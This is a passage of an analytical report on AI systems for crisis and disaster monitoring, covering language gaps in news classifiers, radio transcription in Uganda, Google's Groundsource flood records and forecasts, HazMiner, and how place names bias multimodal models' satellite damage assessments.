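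Semnani and colleagues conclude that the best models could support people who monitor the news in many languages but not replace them. They name Somali and Burmese as exceptions, where even these models lag behind. Their test probably understates what the best models can do now, because the GPT-4o version they used dates from 2024. It also leaves out a harder part of monitoring, noticing attacks in an ordinary stream of news, because every article came from ACLED's files and described an event.

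### Why an average hides the problem

Suppose a system receives 10,000 reports of real crises, and 2% of them are in a language it handles badly.

| | Reports | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-supported languages | 9,800 | 8,820 | 90% |
| Poorly supported language | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All reports | 10,000 | 8,900 | 89% |

If the system worked equally well in every language, its overall recall would be 90%. Missing six in ten reports in the neglected language lowers that by only one percentage point. The developer could make up for this by raising recall in the other languages from 90% to about 91%, without finding any more reports in the neglected one.

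Giving every language equal weight in the average makes a low score in one language only slightly more visible. If a system scores 90% in 19 languages and 40% in one, its average is 87.5%. LEMONADE's test set weights languages almost equally, because it has at most 500 articles per language, but readers can't tell from GPT-4o mini's overall score of 70% that it scored 52% in Burmese.

The 2% may also understate the share of people the failure affects. If few speakers of the language are online, they could make up 10% of the people at risk and still send only 2% of the reports.

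A monitoring agency should therefore publish recall for each language, along with the number of reports it tested. In this example, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way because it is based on 200 reports. With only ten reports, the margin would be about 30 points, and the agency could not tell a poor system from a fairly good one.

### Translate into English or read the original?

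A monitoring system can handle many languages by translating every report into English and analysing the translation. Alternatively, it can use a multilingual model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. A classifier trained on English tweets can then sort tweets in other languages.

Sánchez and colleagues compared translation with multilingual models on Spanish and Italian tweets and found that neither was clearly better. The best F1 scores for earthquakes in Latin America were 86 with translation and 85 with a multilingual model. For an explosion in Venezuela, they were 84 and 85, respectively. Adding or substituting English training examples generally helped, which is encouraging for languages with few labelled tweets. But Spanish and Italian have excellent translation software, so the similarity in scores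 may not hold for a language such as Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four openly available models on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. They used spBLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores below 20 as a substantial loss of information and scores above 35 as generally understandable. The table gives the best score from any of the four models.

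| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 31 | 20 |
| Tigrinya | 33 | 17 |
| Dari | 34 | 17 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 36 | 21 |
| Amharic | 37 | 25 |
| French | 45 | 37 |
| Burmese | 58 | 52 |

Translation into English usually worked better than translation from English. A monitoring system might therefore translate a Tigrinya report well enough to learn of a flood, but an agency might still be unable to translate a warning reliably into Tigrinya.

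There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. NLLB-200, which Meta built for low-resource languages, scored 14 when translating Latin American Spanish into English, less than half its score for Tigrinya. A fault in the test is a more likely explanation than poor translation. Four rows of the results also give identical values for two different measures, which looks like a copying error. Even an accurate spBLEU score measures a translation's wording rather than its usefulness. A clumsy translation may still preserve the location and date of a flood, while a fluent one may reverse the meaning of a report by dropping the word "not".

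Translating reports before classifying them adds a step at which facts can be lost. Suppose translation keeps the key facts in 80% of crisis reports, and an English classifier correctly identifies 90% of those. This method then finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the crisis reports. A multilingual model that reads the originals would do better only if it found more than 72%. An agency can also run both and keep any report that either one flags. If the multilingual model found 65% and the two methods failed independently, recall would be 1 − (0.28 × 0.35), or about 90%. In practice, they will often fail on the same reports, and keeping reports flagged by either one also keeps the false alarms from both.

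Ticona and Anastasopoulos also tested whether a model judges urgency consistently. They machine-translated 100 invented emergencies into 29 languages and asked Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, to rate each one. It rated a major gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "High" in Spanish, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it gave no usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios.

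The test can't separate bad judgement from bad translation. In the Chinese version, the gas leak was translated as an "atmospheric leak". The instructions were also in each language, and Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos say that human ratings were far more consistent, but they had only eight annotators in four languages, and their text and figure are inconsistent about which pattern of changes belongs to the humans. The gas leak still shows that the same emergency can drop from the top of a queue to the bottom when the language of the report changes.

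Larger models have some of the same weaknesses. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study that tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 in six South Asian languages. It found that the models were worse at judging the urgency of health messages when people typed them in Latin letters. The Malayalam tweets from Kerala were also written in Latin letters.

A monitoring system that reads only English can miss facts even when English coverage is good. *Cross-Lingual Query-Based Summarization of Crisis-Related Social Media* (2022) notes that messages in different languages about the same crisis often contain complementary information.

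### Crisis news on the radio

Text datasets leave out what people say on the radio. In Uganda's 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information, while 7% named the internet. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis estimate that Ugandan stations broadcast about 7.5 million words a day, around 80 times as many as the national daily papers print.

Their team at Pulse Lab Kampala, a UN data laboratory, built a tool to search these broadcasts:

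1. Small computers with FM antennas recorded stations in Kampala and Gulu.
2. Speech recognition software turned Luganda and Acholi speech into text.
3. Filters searched the text for keywords and rejected misleading phrases. The health filter, for example, ignored "okulya obulamu", which literally means "eating life" but is used for enjoying oneself.
4. Analysts listened to the matching clips, discarded the irrelevant ones and translated the rest.

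The software recognised about 50% of words in Luganda and 60% in Acholi. It did better with newsreaders than with callers, so it was weakest with the eyewitnesses a monitor most needs to hear. About 96% of the 80,166 matches that analysts checked were irrelevant, and adverts alone produced 23% of the matches. The team does not report recall for disasters, but in a separate test with a charity's campaign song, the software caught 23 of 34 broadcasts.

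The remaining clips included reports of small disasters that newspapers and official records usually miss. One described a hailstorm that destroyed 13 buildings, two health centres and about 100 acres of crops. Other reports were too vague to map. Only 36% mentioned a location, a figure that apparently refers to central Uganda.

Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues (2022), in *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus*, later trained a Luganda system on 107 hours of radio and 162 hours of volunteers reading aloud. The standard measure of such systems is the word error rate:

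word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

One paper's speech recognition system had an error rate of 33% for people reading aloud and 47% for radio, where speakers interrupt each other and music plays in the background. An earlier system for Somali radio, cited in the same paper, had an error rate of about 54% after training on barely an hour and a half of transcribed speech.

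A system can also work less well for some speakers of a language than for others. An early version of the Luganda system had an error rate of 71% for women and 54% for men. Its training data included nearly 68 hours of men's speech and 7.5 hours of women's. The test used 14 minutes of speech from each group, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a monitor with this fault would miss more of what women report.

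A poor transcript can still be good enough to raise an alarm. Mukiibi and colleagues tested 112 clips that contained one of five words related to COVID-19, and the early version of the software found the word in 91 (81%). When they set the software to favour these words, it found 98 (88%) but also produced six false matches in 122 other clips. They tried several settings on the same clips, so the improvement may be smaller on new recordings.

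Repetition helps too. If the software recognises "cholera" half the time and a caller says it three times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, provided the errors are independent. The village's name is harder to catch because the caller may say it only once, and Pulse Lab's software could recognise only the 14,381 words in its Acholi vocabulary.

Voice messages on phones need the same software, but most are private, so a monitor can use them only if people choose to send them in.

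### What LLMs have changed, and for whom

Before LLMs, a monitoring agency usually needed thousands of labelled examples in a language to train software to sort reports in it. Without any labelled examples from the LEMONADE dataset, GPT-4o identified event types in Burmese, Somali and Hebrew articles more accurately than every model Semnani and colleagues had trained on that dataset. For these languages, using a stronger general model worked better than collecting a few hundred labelled articles and training a smaller model on them.

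Models can also improve in languages with far less digital text. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) tested models on general tasks, including one that covered more than 1,500 languages, and found that further training on translated text improved results in low-resource languages. But scores in those languages were still lower than in better-supported ones, and sorting general text is a different task from finding an attack in a hurried message.

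LEMONADE leaves out about 80 of the languages in ACLED's sources. Current models may read some of them well, but an agency can't learn that from the benchmark. Ticona and Anastasopoulos recommend testing a system on the language varieties that affected people actually use before deploying it. For written languages, a few native speakers could do this by checking a sample of old reports. Mostly spoken languages need recordings and transcripts first. Mukiibi and colleagues believed their Luganda collection was the first publicly available radio dataset in sub-Saharan Africa.

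## What happens when AI turns news into disaster records and warnings?

Software that can read dozens of languages can search old news for disasters that no database recorded. Google used this approach to build Groundsource, a dataset of past floods that it released in early 2026. It then used the dataset to train a model that warns cities of flash floods.

Flash floods leave few other records. They typically begin within six hours of heavy rain, often far from any river gauge, and satellites can miss them because of clouds or the timing of a pass. GDACS has only about 10,000 entries, mostly for high-impact floods. Yet *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) cites a World Meteorological Organization figure that flash floods cause about 85% of flood deaths worldwide.

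### From news articles to flood records

*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes the main steps. Some of the numbers below come from HyperAI Super Neural's summary of the project's technical paper, *How Google's Gemini Extracted 2.6 Million Flood Events from 150 Countries' News*.

1. Software scores web pages by how much they concern flooding. About 9.5 million pages passed the threshold, and about 7.5 million of them had usable text.
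2. Translation software turns articles in other languages into English. The articles come in 80 languages.
3. Gemini, Google's large language model, decides whether each article reports a real flood or only a warning, a policy meeting or a general discussion of risk. It accepted about 5 million articles.
4. Gemini extracts the dates and places. If an article says "last Tuesday", it counts back from the date of publication.
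5. Mapping software matches each place name to an area, such as a district, a neighbourhood or a street.
6. The system merges reports that overlap in place and time. It discards any result that covers more than 5,000 square kilometres, stretches over 500 km or lasts more than seven days.

*Groundsource* describes a dataset of 2.6 million records from more than 150 countries, dating back to 2000. A conference abstract with the same title, by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), describes a version with about 800,000 records.

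One large flood can appear in Groundsource as several records, for example one for each town it hit, according to the website *google groundsource explorer*. So although Groundsource has about 260 times as many records as GDACS has entries, it may not cover 260 times as many floods.

Floods with little coverage are the most likely to be lost when AI turns news into records. When Google compared Gemini's decisions with those of human annotators, Gemini recognised about 90% of the articles that reported a real flood. At that rate, a flood with 20 articles will almost certainly be detected, but a flood with only one has about a 10% chance of being missed. Even if Gemini recognises that article, a mistranslation or an unknown village name can still remove the flood at a later step.

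### What the accuracy figures cover

Google's reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen records against the original news. Of these, 60% had both the right place and the right time. Another 22% were close enough to be useful, such as those that named the correct district or were within a day of the flood's peak. That makes 82% usable and implies that nearly half a million of the 2.6 million records are not.

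The sample is large enough to estimate a worldwide average but not averages for most regions. Africa has about 4% of the records, so a random sample of 400 would include about 17 African ones. Even if 82% of those were usable, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. African records could well be worse than average, because place-name tools are biased towards wealthier regions.

Google also compared Groundsource with GDACS and found that Groundsource captured 85–100% of the severe floods GDACS recorded between 2020 and 2026. This is good evidence that the system rarely misses a major disaster, but it provides little evidence of how well the system detects small or rural floods.

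Severe floods are rare. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) used 2,428 GDACS floods from the past decade to test weather forecasts, and only 88 of them had reached orange or red, the levels for mass deaths or displacement. Disasters of that size attract many reporters, so one would expect Groundsource's recall to rise with severity, and it does, according to HyperAI Super Neural's summary.

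GDACS also relies mainly on written reports for floods, so a flood that never reached the news is probably missing from both lists and can't lower the score.

Groundsource may also miss parts of a disaster that counts as a match. Suppose a flood hits two cities and 50 villages, and Groundsource has records only for the cities. If one overlapping record is enough for a match, the whole flood counts as captured.

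### Where the records are

Groundsource gives the outline, size and dates of each flooded area, but not its country or the source and language of the news article. *Dissecting Groundsource*, by an analyst who writes as rdjarbeng (2026), uses the outlines to sort all 2,646,302 records by region.

| Region | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 590,000 | 22.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 489,000 | 18.5% |
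| South Asia | 484,000 | 18.3% |
| North America | 412,000 | 15.6% |
| South America | 249,000 | 9.4% |
| East Asia | 180,000 | 6.8% |
| Africa | 111,000 | 4.2% |
| Other regions | 131,000 | 4.9% |

By rdjarbeng's figures, Africa has about 17% of the world's population, four times its share of the records. The right comparison is with flood exposure rather than population, because a desert city that never floods should have no records however many people live there. Flood exposure means how many people live where floods happen and how often those floods occur. De Brito and colleagues similarly suggest dividing counts of disaster impacts by the number of people exposed.

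The size of the gap depends on Africa's share of the world's exposure to flash floods. Africa has 4.2% of the records. If it had 10% of the exposure, its share of the records would be too small by a factor of 2.4. If it had 20%, the factor would be nearly five. There would be no gap only if Africa had about 4.2% of the exposure, which seems unlikely. A gap almost certainly exists, but the fourfold figure is not a good measure of its size.

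Even with a good estimate of exposure, the number of records wouldn't show directly how many floods are missing:

records = floods × share of floods reported × records per reported flood

Thin news coverage reduces both the number of floods in a dataset and the detail about each one. In a hypothetical example, two regions each have 1,000 floods. In the first, news outlets report 80% of the floods and name five places in each, which gives 4,000 records, one per place. In the second, they report 40% and name two places in each, which gives 800. The second region has half as many reported floods but only a fifth as many records.

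The gap is harder to explain because information about sources is missing. Users can't tell how many African records came from articles in Hausa, Arabic or French, or whether most came from foreign news agencies.

The dataset is also uneven over time. Only 1.5% of the records are from 2000–2009, while 65% are from 2020 or later, and 2024 has about twice as many as 2020. Much of that increase must come from the growth of online news, though some may reflect more flooding. Zlydenko and his co-authors acknowledge the bias towards recent years in their conference abstract, along with biases related to population and news coverage. A researcher who used the raw counts to study climate change could mistake the growth of online news for an increase in flooding.

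### From records to warnings

Google's flash-flood model estimates the chance of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each square of a 20-kilometre grid. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* explains that the model uses the past seven days of weather and a forecast for the next day. The rainfall data come from the US agencies NASA and NOAA, and the forecasts come from the European weather centre ECMWF and from Google DeepMind. The model also uses fixed facts about each square, such as terrain, how well the soil absorbs water and how built-up the area is.

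Google uses Groundsource to train and test the model, but the daily forecasts use only weather data and the fixed facts, not news. A city can therefore get a warning even if no journalist has ever reported on a flood there.

News coverage can still affect who gets warned if the model is trained on flood records drawn from the news. Suppose two cities each have 100 equally heavy storms, and each city floods in 50 of them. Journalists report 40 of the floods in the first city and 10 in the second. If the engineers treat every day without a record as a day without a flood, these storms appear to cause flooding 40% of the time in the first city and 10% in the second. A model that warns people when the risk exceeds 20% would then warn only the first city.

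This happens only if the model can distinguish between the cities. If their terrain, soil and buildings look the same in the data, it will learn the average, 25%, and issue warnings for both. Records from the well-reported city then raise the risk estimate for the poorly reported one. But if poorly reported cities share features that well-reported ones lack, the model could learn to underestimate their risk. One of its inputs is how built-up an area is, which is probably related to how many journalists work there.

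Other sources of training data have similar gaps. In *DELUGE*, Kawakami, Cayan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict flood damage in the United States from claims to the national flood insurance programme. A day when nobody in an area filed a claim counts as a day without damage in the training data. But uninsured losses, which produce no claims, make up about two-thirds of all flood losses. Kawakami and colleagues are clear that they predict insured damage, but emergency managers who used the forecasts to decide where people needed help would tend to overlook uninsured households.

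### Who is outside the forecast

Google issues flash-flood forecasts only for areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre. A grid square covers 400 square kilometres, so it needs about 40,000 people to qualify. If a square contains a town of 30,000 and otherwise empty countryside, its average density is 75 people per square kilometre and the town gets no forecast.

Zlydenko and Cohen say Google started with cities because news reports are denser there, and Google's help page also attributes this limit to the dataset. This is the clearest case of sparse news coverage leaving places without warnings. The limit is still defensible, because trusting a forecast that nobody can check might harm people.

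Google's flash-flood model covers areas based on population density, so it includes crowded farmland, for example in Bangladesh, even though Google describes the covered areas as urban. The people it excludes mainly live in sparsely populated areas. Some of them can get Flood Hub's river forecasts, which cover more than two billion people, but those forecasts don't help a village where heavy rain floods the streets and no river overflows. The flash-flood model also doesn't predict floods caused by a failed dam or levee.

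### When the news marks its own test

Google measured the model's precision against Groundsource itself. If the model predicts a flood and Groundsource has a matching record, the alert counts as correct. If the flood happened but no article reported it, the alert counts as a false alarm. Assuming the records are correct:

measured precision = true precision × share of correctly predicted floods that are in the dataset

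Suppose the model issues 100 alerts in each of two countries, and 60 are correct in both. The news covers 90% of the floods in the first country and 30% in the second. Precision measured against news reports is then 54% in the first (60 × 0.9) and 18% in the second (60 × 0.3), although the model works equally well in both.

Google trained and tested the model on separate periods and places, so it can't score well by memorising particular floods. This separation doesn't correct for unreported floods, because the test data have the same kinds of gaps as the training data. If engineers chose between versions of the model by measured precision, they would tend to favour one that issued fewer alerts in poorly reported countries.

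Zlydenko and Cohen recognise that the measured precision is probably too low, and a manual check supports this. Their team reviewed 100 alerts per continent and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. But that sample is too small to measure how precision varies among African countries, and reviewers would still have counted a real flood as a false alarm if they found no trace of it.

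Google measured recall against GDACS, which is at least a separate list, but this measurement has a different problem because it leaves out countries with fewer than ten GDACS floods. Leaving them out makes statistical sense. If the model catches 22% of a country's floods, it would still miss all nine in a sample of nine about one time in ten, and the country would wrongly appear to have no working forecast.

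A country can have few GDACS floods because it rarely floods or because few people report its floods. Leaving out both kinds of country removes some of the places where a test matters most. Zlydenko and Cohen say many African countries have too little independent data to judge the model's accuracy there. People in these countries may receive forecasts without anyone knowing what share of floods the model predicts.

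Where Google could measure both recall and precision, its model did about as well in much of South America and Southeast Asia as in the richest countries. Google estimated that flash-flood warnings from the US National Weather Service, converted to the same 20-kilometre grid and 24-hour periods, had a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%, which means they missed nearly four floods in five. The comparison shows how hard the task is, but not which system is better, because the service designs its warnings for smaller areas and shorter periods. Google says its model achieves similar results in many of the countries that flood most often.

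A fairer test needs flood records that don't come from the news, such as satellite images or local surveys.

### HazMiner and the disasters below the threshold

Researchers in Brussels have built a similar system, HazMiner, to improve records in poorer countries. It grew out of work on tropical Africa, which Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets (2024) described in *A semi-automatic natural language tool to minimize systematic biases*. HazMiner processes articles from GDELT paragraph by paragraph. Several small, openly available models translate the text, identify the type of hazard, and extract the place, time and number of victims. HazMiner then groups paragraphs about the same place and time into one event.

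*A new global dataset of geo-hydrological hazards and their impacts* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2026) reports results from 6.4 million articles in 58 languages. The slides for the talk *A new global dataset on geo-hydrological hazards and their impacts* (2026) compare these results with EM-DAT's figures for 2017–2024.

| Hazard | EM-DAT | HazMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 1,089 | 21,411 |
| Landslides | 169 | 7,659 |
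| Flash floods | 268 | 3,606 |
| Total | 1,526 | 32,676 |

Much of the difference comes from small events. HazMiner found 784 events that each killed between one and nine people, below EM-DAT's criterion of ten deaths. These events killed 3,578 people in total. Some might still qualify for EM-DAT under its other criteria. About 94% of HazMiner's events had no reported deaths, and many of these would also be too small for EM-DAT.

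These numbers are hard to compare because the databases count events differently. HazMiner treats the July 2021 floods in western and central Europe as one event, based on 31,992 paragraphs. EM-DAT has seven entries for them, one per country. Groundsource probably has many more, since it can create a record for each town.

Some of the events HazMiner records may not have happened. In *Review of egusphere-2026-722* (2026), an anonymous reviewer objected that finding more events is an improvement only if the extra ones are real, and that the researchers hadn't ruled out large numbers of false ones. Another reviewer, whose comments appear with the preprint *Unravelling information on impactful geo-hydrological hazard events with HazMiner* (2026), calculated that HazMiner's paragraph classifier has a precision of only about 60%.

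Location errors could also lead to records of floods in the wrong place. HazMiner gives each paragraph the weighted average of the locations it mentions. If a paragraph describes floods in Nairobi and Kampala, the average could fall in western Kenya, where there may have been no flood. Other paragraphs would probably outweigh this one in a region with many articles, but in a region with few, HazMiner could record it as a separate event.

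Valkenborg replied that HazMiner is meant to complement other sources, not to be free of bias. He proposed marking each event with a measure of reliability, filtering out articles that only warn of floods, and checking the dates against an existing landslide catalogue. He said the team used a small translation model, which makes more mistakes than a large one would, because translation took six months even with the small model.

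HazMiner has one clear advantage over Groundsource for studying blind spots. According to the *HazMiner dataset* page, it keeps the web address, language and source country of every article. Users can therefore check a doubtful flood record against the original report, or find out which regions depend on foreign media for coverage.

### Choosing a different source

The number of floods recorded can depend heavily on which sources are searched. *Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (2026) compiled records of floods in Pakistan from June to December 2025. ReliefWeb listed six, while a wider search that included UN agencies, national media and Wikipedia found 23. Local experts then contributed eight urban floods in Punjab, although it is unclear whether the 23 already include them. Either way, the experts knew of floods that the written sources had missed, even in towns, where news coverage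 is expected to be best.

Adding languages also helps. *A multilingual tool for the documentation of impactful geo-hydrological hazards* (Valkenborg, Dewitte and Smets, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of HazMiner, non-English paragraphs, mainly Spanish and Portuguese, outnumbered English ones five to one in South and Central America. National newspapers can also add detail. *Framing of disaster impact in online news media* (2025), a study of Malawi, recommends using local news to enrich institutional disaster databases.

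Changing the source can reverse the geographic pattern. When rdjarbeng applied the same general method to the World Health Organization's outbreak notices, 50.7% of the events were in Africa, compared with 4.2% of the Groundsource records. From this, rdjarbeng concludes that Africa's low share comes from the choice of source rather than an inherent weakness of the method.

The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak support for it. The percentage appears to come from 213 events. Outbreaks of cholera, Ebola and Marburg virus also occur largely in Africa, so even an unbiased source would show a high share there. WHO also chooses which outbreaks to write about, and its notices have gaps when governments report outbreaks late or not at all. The Pakistani example is better evidence because it compares different sources for the same hazard, country and period.

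### Does this widen coverage or copy the gaps?

Groundsource has greatly increased the number of African flood records that people can look up. It has about 111,000, roughly 11 times the number of GDACS entries for the whole world. Even if only 60% are accurate in both place and time, that leaves about 67,000. Fewer than half of developing countries have warning systems that cover several hazards, so for many cities the realistic alternative to an imperfect forecast is no forecast. During trials, an official from the Southern African Development Community, a group of governments, reported a verified alert, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Groundsource and 24-Hour Urban Flash-Flood Forecasts From News Reports*. This is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows that the forecasts can work in a region with few records.

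As with social media posts, the harm would come from treating a lack of records or alerts as evidence of safety. If a donor used Groundsource to decide which regions flood most, Europe would appear to need more help than South Asia. An emergency office that replaced phone calls to district officials with a map of alerts could lose its only source of news about places the model doesn't cover.

Users may not know about these limits. ITU's *Google Groundsource*, an entry in a catalogue of early-warning tools, repeats the 60%, 82% and 85–100% figures without mentioning how few of the records are from Africa. It also lists rural areas among the settings where the tool operates. The dataset contains some rural floods, but a disaster agency could easily take that listing to mean that rural areas get flash-flood forecasts.

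The evidence that such systems widen coverage is stronger for records than for warnings. A count can show that there are more records, but showing that a warning system works requires independent flood data, which many African countries lack. The density limit definitely carries gaps in news coverage over into the warnings. It is reasonable to worry that the model also underestimates the risk in poorly reported cities, but nobody can confirm this from Groundsource alone. Until someone tests it, agencies should treat an alert in such a city as useful information but draw no conclusion from the absence of one.

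### Plans for rural areas

When Google launched the flash-flood forecasts in March 2026, it said it was working to improve the model in rural areas, make the grid finer and add more real-time weather data, but gave no date. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), a Google paper that mentions a heatwave in June, still describes the forecasts as urban. Google's help page says only that the company plans to expand to other areas over time.

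Weather data have improved since then. In November, Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) announced open datasets covering several decades, including one for mapping rain and snowfall worldwide. Better rainfall data could help a model recognise dangerous storms over the countryside, but they don't show which of those storms flooded a village.

rdjarbeng suggests combining news with satellite radar, reports from residents and transcripts of local radio. Radio may be hard to use, since most of the clips in the Ugandan project didn't include a location. Google would need to know a flood's location to within about 20 km before it could use the report to train or test its model.

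## How do AI models divide attention among places?

AI models are beginning to influence which places get attention first when several need help at once. Researchers are developing models that assess damage in satellite images and help to allocate rescue teams, while people ask chatbots what is happening in a war. AI-mediated attention is the way that systems that rank, summarise, answer or recommend divide public or official attention among crises. These systems draw partly on what they learned about a place in training, so uneven coverage of past crises can distort their answers about a new one, even when they have clear evidence of the damage.

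### One image, several place names

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested 27 multimodal models, which are language models that also take images. Fourteen were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, and 13 were proprietary, available only through their makers. The tests used 240 pairs of satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings.

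Each model answered yes or no to whether an image showed buildings that a disaster had damaged or destroyed. The researchers changed only the sentence before the question, which never mentioned a disaster. In three versions, this sentence named the place in the image, the site of a different well-known disaster, or a control place without a well-known disaster, such as Marseille or the Japanese city of Kofu. The fourth version left the sentence out. The table shows averages over all 27 models.

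| Place named | False alarms on intact areas | Damaged areas found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| The site of another disaster | 8.7% | 65.4% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the true site raised the false alarm rate by 5.2 percentage points and recall by 4.2. The models flagged more damage in both damaged and intact areas but did not get better at distinguishing them. Naming a control place made the models flag less damage, and they missed nearly half of the real damage.

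Suppose two districts each have 900 intact areas and 100 damaged ones, and a model performs at these average rates. In a district that had a famous disaster, it reports damage in about 186 areas, 73 of them correctly. In a district that it treats like a control place, it reports damage in about 77 areas, 55 of them correctly. An official who sent teams in proportion to the reports would send about 70% of them to the first district, although both have the same number of damaged areas. Reports from the second district would also be much more likely to be correct.

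The models differed widely. Naming the true place raised the false-alarm rate from 22% to 34% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but left it at about 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. With a control place, recall fell for every model except Claude Opus 5.5, including a drop from 53% to 19% for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

For blind spots, missed damage matters more than false alarms, but the evidence for it is less direct because the control places were never the ones in the images. A model given a picture of Haiti labelled "Marseille" may behave differently from one given the correct name of a little-known Haitian village. False labels can't explain the whole drop in recall, because the names of other disaster sites were also false labels and lowered recall by only about three points. But the comparison doesn't show how much damage models miss when a request correctly names an obscure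 place.

### A reasonable guess that doesn't help

It is reasonable to expect damage in a place that recently had a disaster. Adding the month and year of the disaster to the true place name raised false alarms on the intact images to 21.6%. But those images were taken before the disaster, so the date was misleading and some of the errors were understandable.

A second set of images avoids this problem, with 137 pictures taken after a disaster in areas it had left intact. Naming the place, without a date, raised the models' false alarms on these pictures by 5.6 points. The increase was 16.9 points when the models also received an earlier picture of the same area, even though comparing the two should make it easier to see that nothing has changed. Emergency mappers routinely compare such pairs.

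An expectation based on a town's name can't help a rescue team choose which streets to search, because it is the same for every street in the town. When a model compares towns, the expectation favours the one whose past disasters are best covered in the model's training data.

When the request included the place and date of a disaster, the models reported damaged buildings in 9.2% of answers about a plain grey image, compared with 0.8% when it included neither.

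### Where the models sent rescue teams

Chen and colleagues next had the models make simulated decisions about 21 disasters. For a single site, a model could choose no action, monitoring, an inspection team or a search-and-rescue team. The models sent a team to intact sites 7.8 percentage points more often when the request named the disaster's location than when it named a control place.

In the second task, a model had one rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one, so choosing the intact site left the damaged one without a team. One site had the name of the disaster's location and the other had a control name, and the researchers then swapped the names. Models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster name. All but one of the models showed this pattern.

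No human analyst took part in these decisions. An analyst might catch the error by looking at the image, or might accept the recommendation because the place sounds plausible. The experiments covered only building damage in optical images, so they can't show whether the same thing happens with radar images or reports of hunger and disease. The researchers kept the models' reasoning settings low or switched them off where they could, and more reasoning might change the results.

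### The role of knowledge about past disasters

If the place name works by making the model recall a disaster, it should have a stronger effect when the model has learned more about that disaster. The study measured this knowledge in ten open-weight models using three text-only tests. The tests checked whether a model linked a description of the disaster to the right place, gave Wikipedia's true account a higher probability than an altered one, and could answer factual questions about the disaster.

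Disasters the models had more information about produced larger increases in false alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.55. These increases were less strongly correlated with the death toll, at 0.26. The 2020 Beirut explosion produced the largest increase.

Correlations like these could have other causes, but those are less likely to explain the results of a test on four disasters from 2025 and 2026. The researchers tested each model only on the disasters it didn't recognise. In the open-weight models, labelling the images with their true places and dates didn't increase the false alarm rate, which went from 5.9% to 3.6%. Labelling the same images with the places and dates of famous disasters raised it to 23.7%. The proprietary models showed a weaker version of this pattern, with rates of 1.4% without labels, 3.5% with the true labels and 7.3% with the famous ones.

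How much a model learns about an event depends largely on how often people have written about it. The training text of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, is public, so researchers could count how often each disaster appears in it. The models had learned more about the disasters that appeared more often. Gaps in news and web coverage can therefore affect even a model's answers about satellite images.

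Across three model families, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an 11-point increase in the effect of naming the place and date, so larger models aren't an obvious remedy.

The effect also varied with the language of the request. The place and date raised false alarms by 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions, such as English, Arabic and Japanese, but by only 2.1 points in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The second increase may be smaller because the models failed to connect the translated name with the disaster, so it doesn't show that Hausa speakers get better damage assessments. The models often misread such languages in other tasks too.

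### Leaving the name out

Even if an agency omits the place name, a model may infer a location from the picture. Chen and colleagues collected 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage. In separate requests, they asked where each image came from and whether it showed damage.

Open-weight models sometimes placed images from countries without a recent major war in the wrong country. When they placed an image in a country that had been at war, they reported damage in 19.3% of answers, compared with 6.9% when they placed it in another country without a recent war. They named Ukraine in 58% of the mistaken assignments to war-affected countries, including for some images from Canada and North Korea.

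A model's guess about the country may not cause it to report damage. A bare, dusty street might lead it to do both, naming a war zone and reporting ruins. Damage reports were more strongly associated with a dry climate than with the guessed country. The models reported damage in 46% of answers about undamaged areas of Khartoum, and changing the images' colours to match pictures of Rotterdam made no difference.

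The evidence that a country's reputation affects the answer is stronger for requests that name the country. In the open-weight models, naming a country without a recent major war cut false damage reports from 12.8% to 3.3%, while naming a different war-affected country raised them to 15.0%. An unstated guess about the country could plausibly have a similar effect, but this test doesn't prove it.

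### How the name changes the answer inside a model

The researchers examined the ten open-weight models to find out whether a place name interferes with what a model extracts from an image or leaves that information intact but changes the answer.

Researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to sort damaged areas from intact ones using only the model's internal state at the point where it produces its answer. The probes scored 0.86 whether or not the model was given the place and date, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information about damage was still inside the model, even when its answer was wrong.

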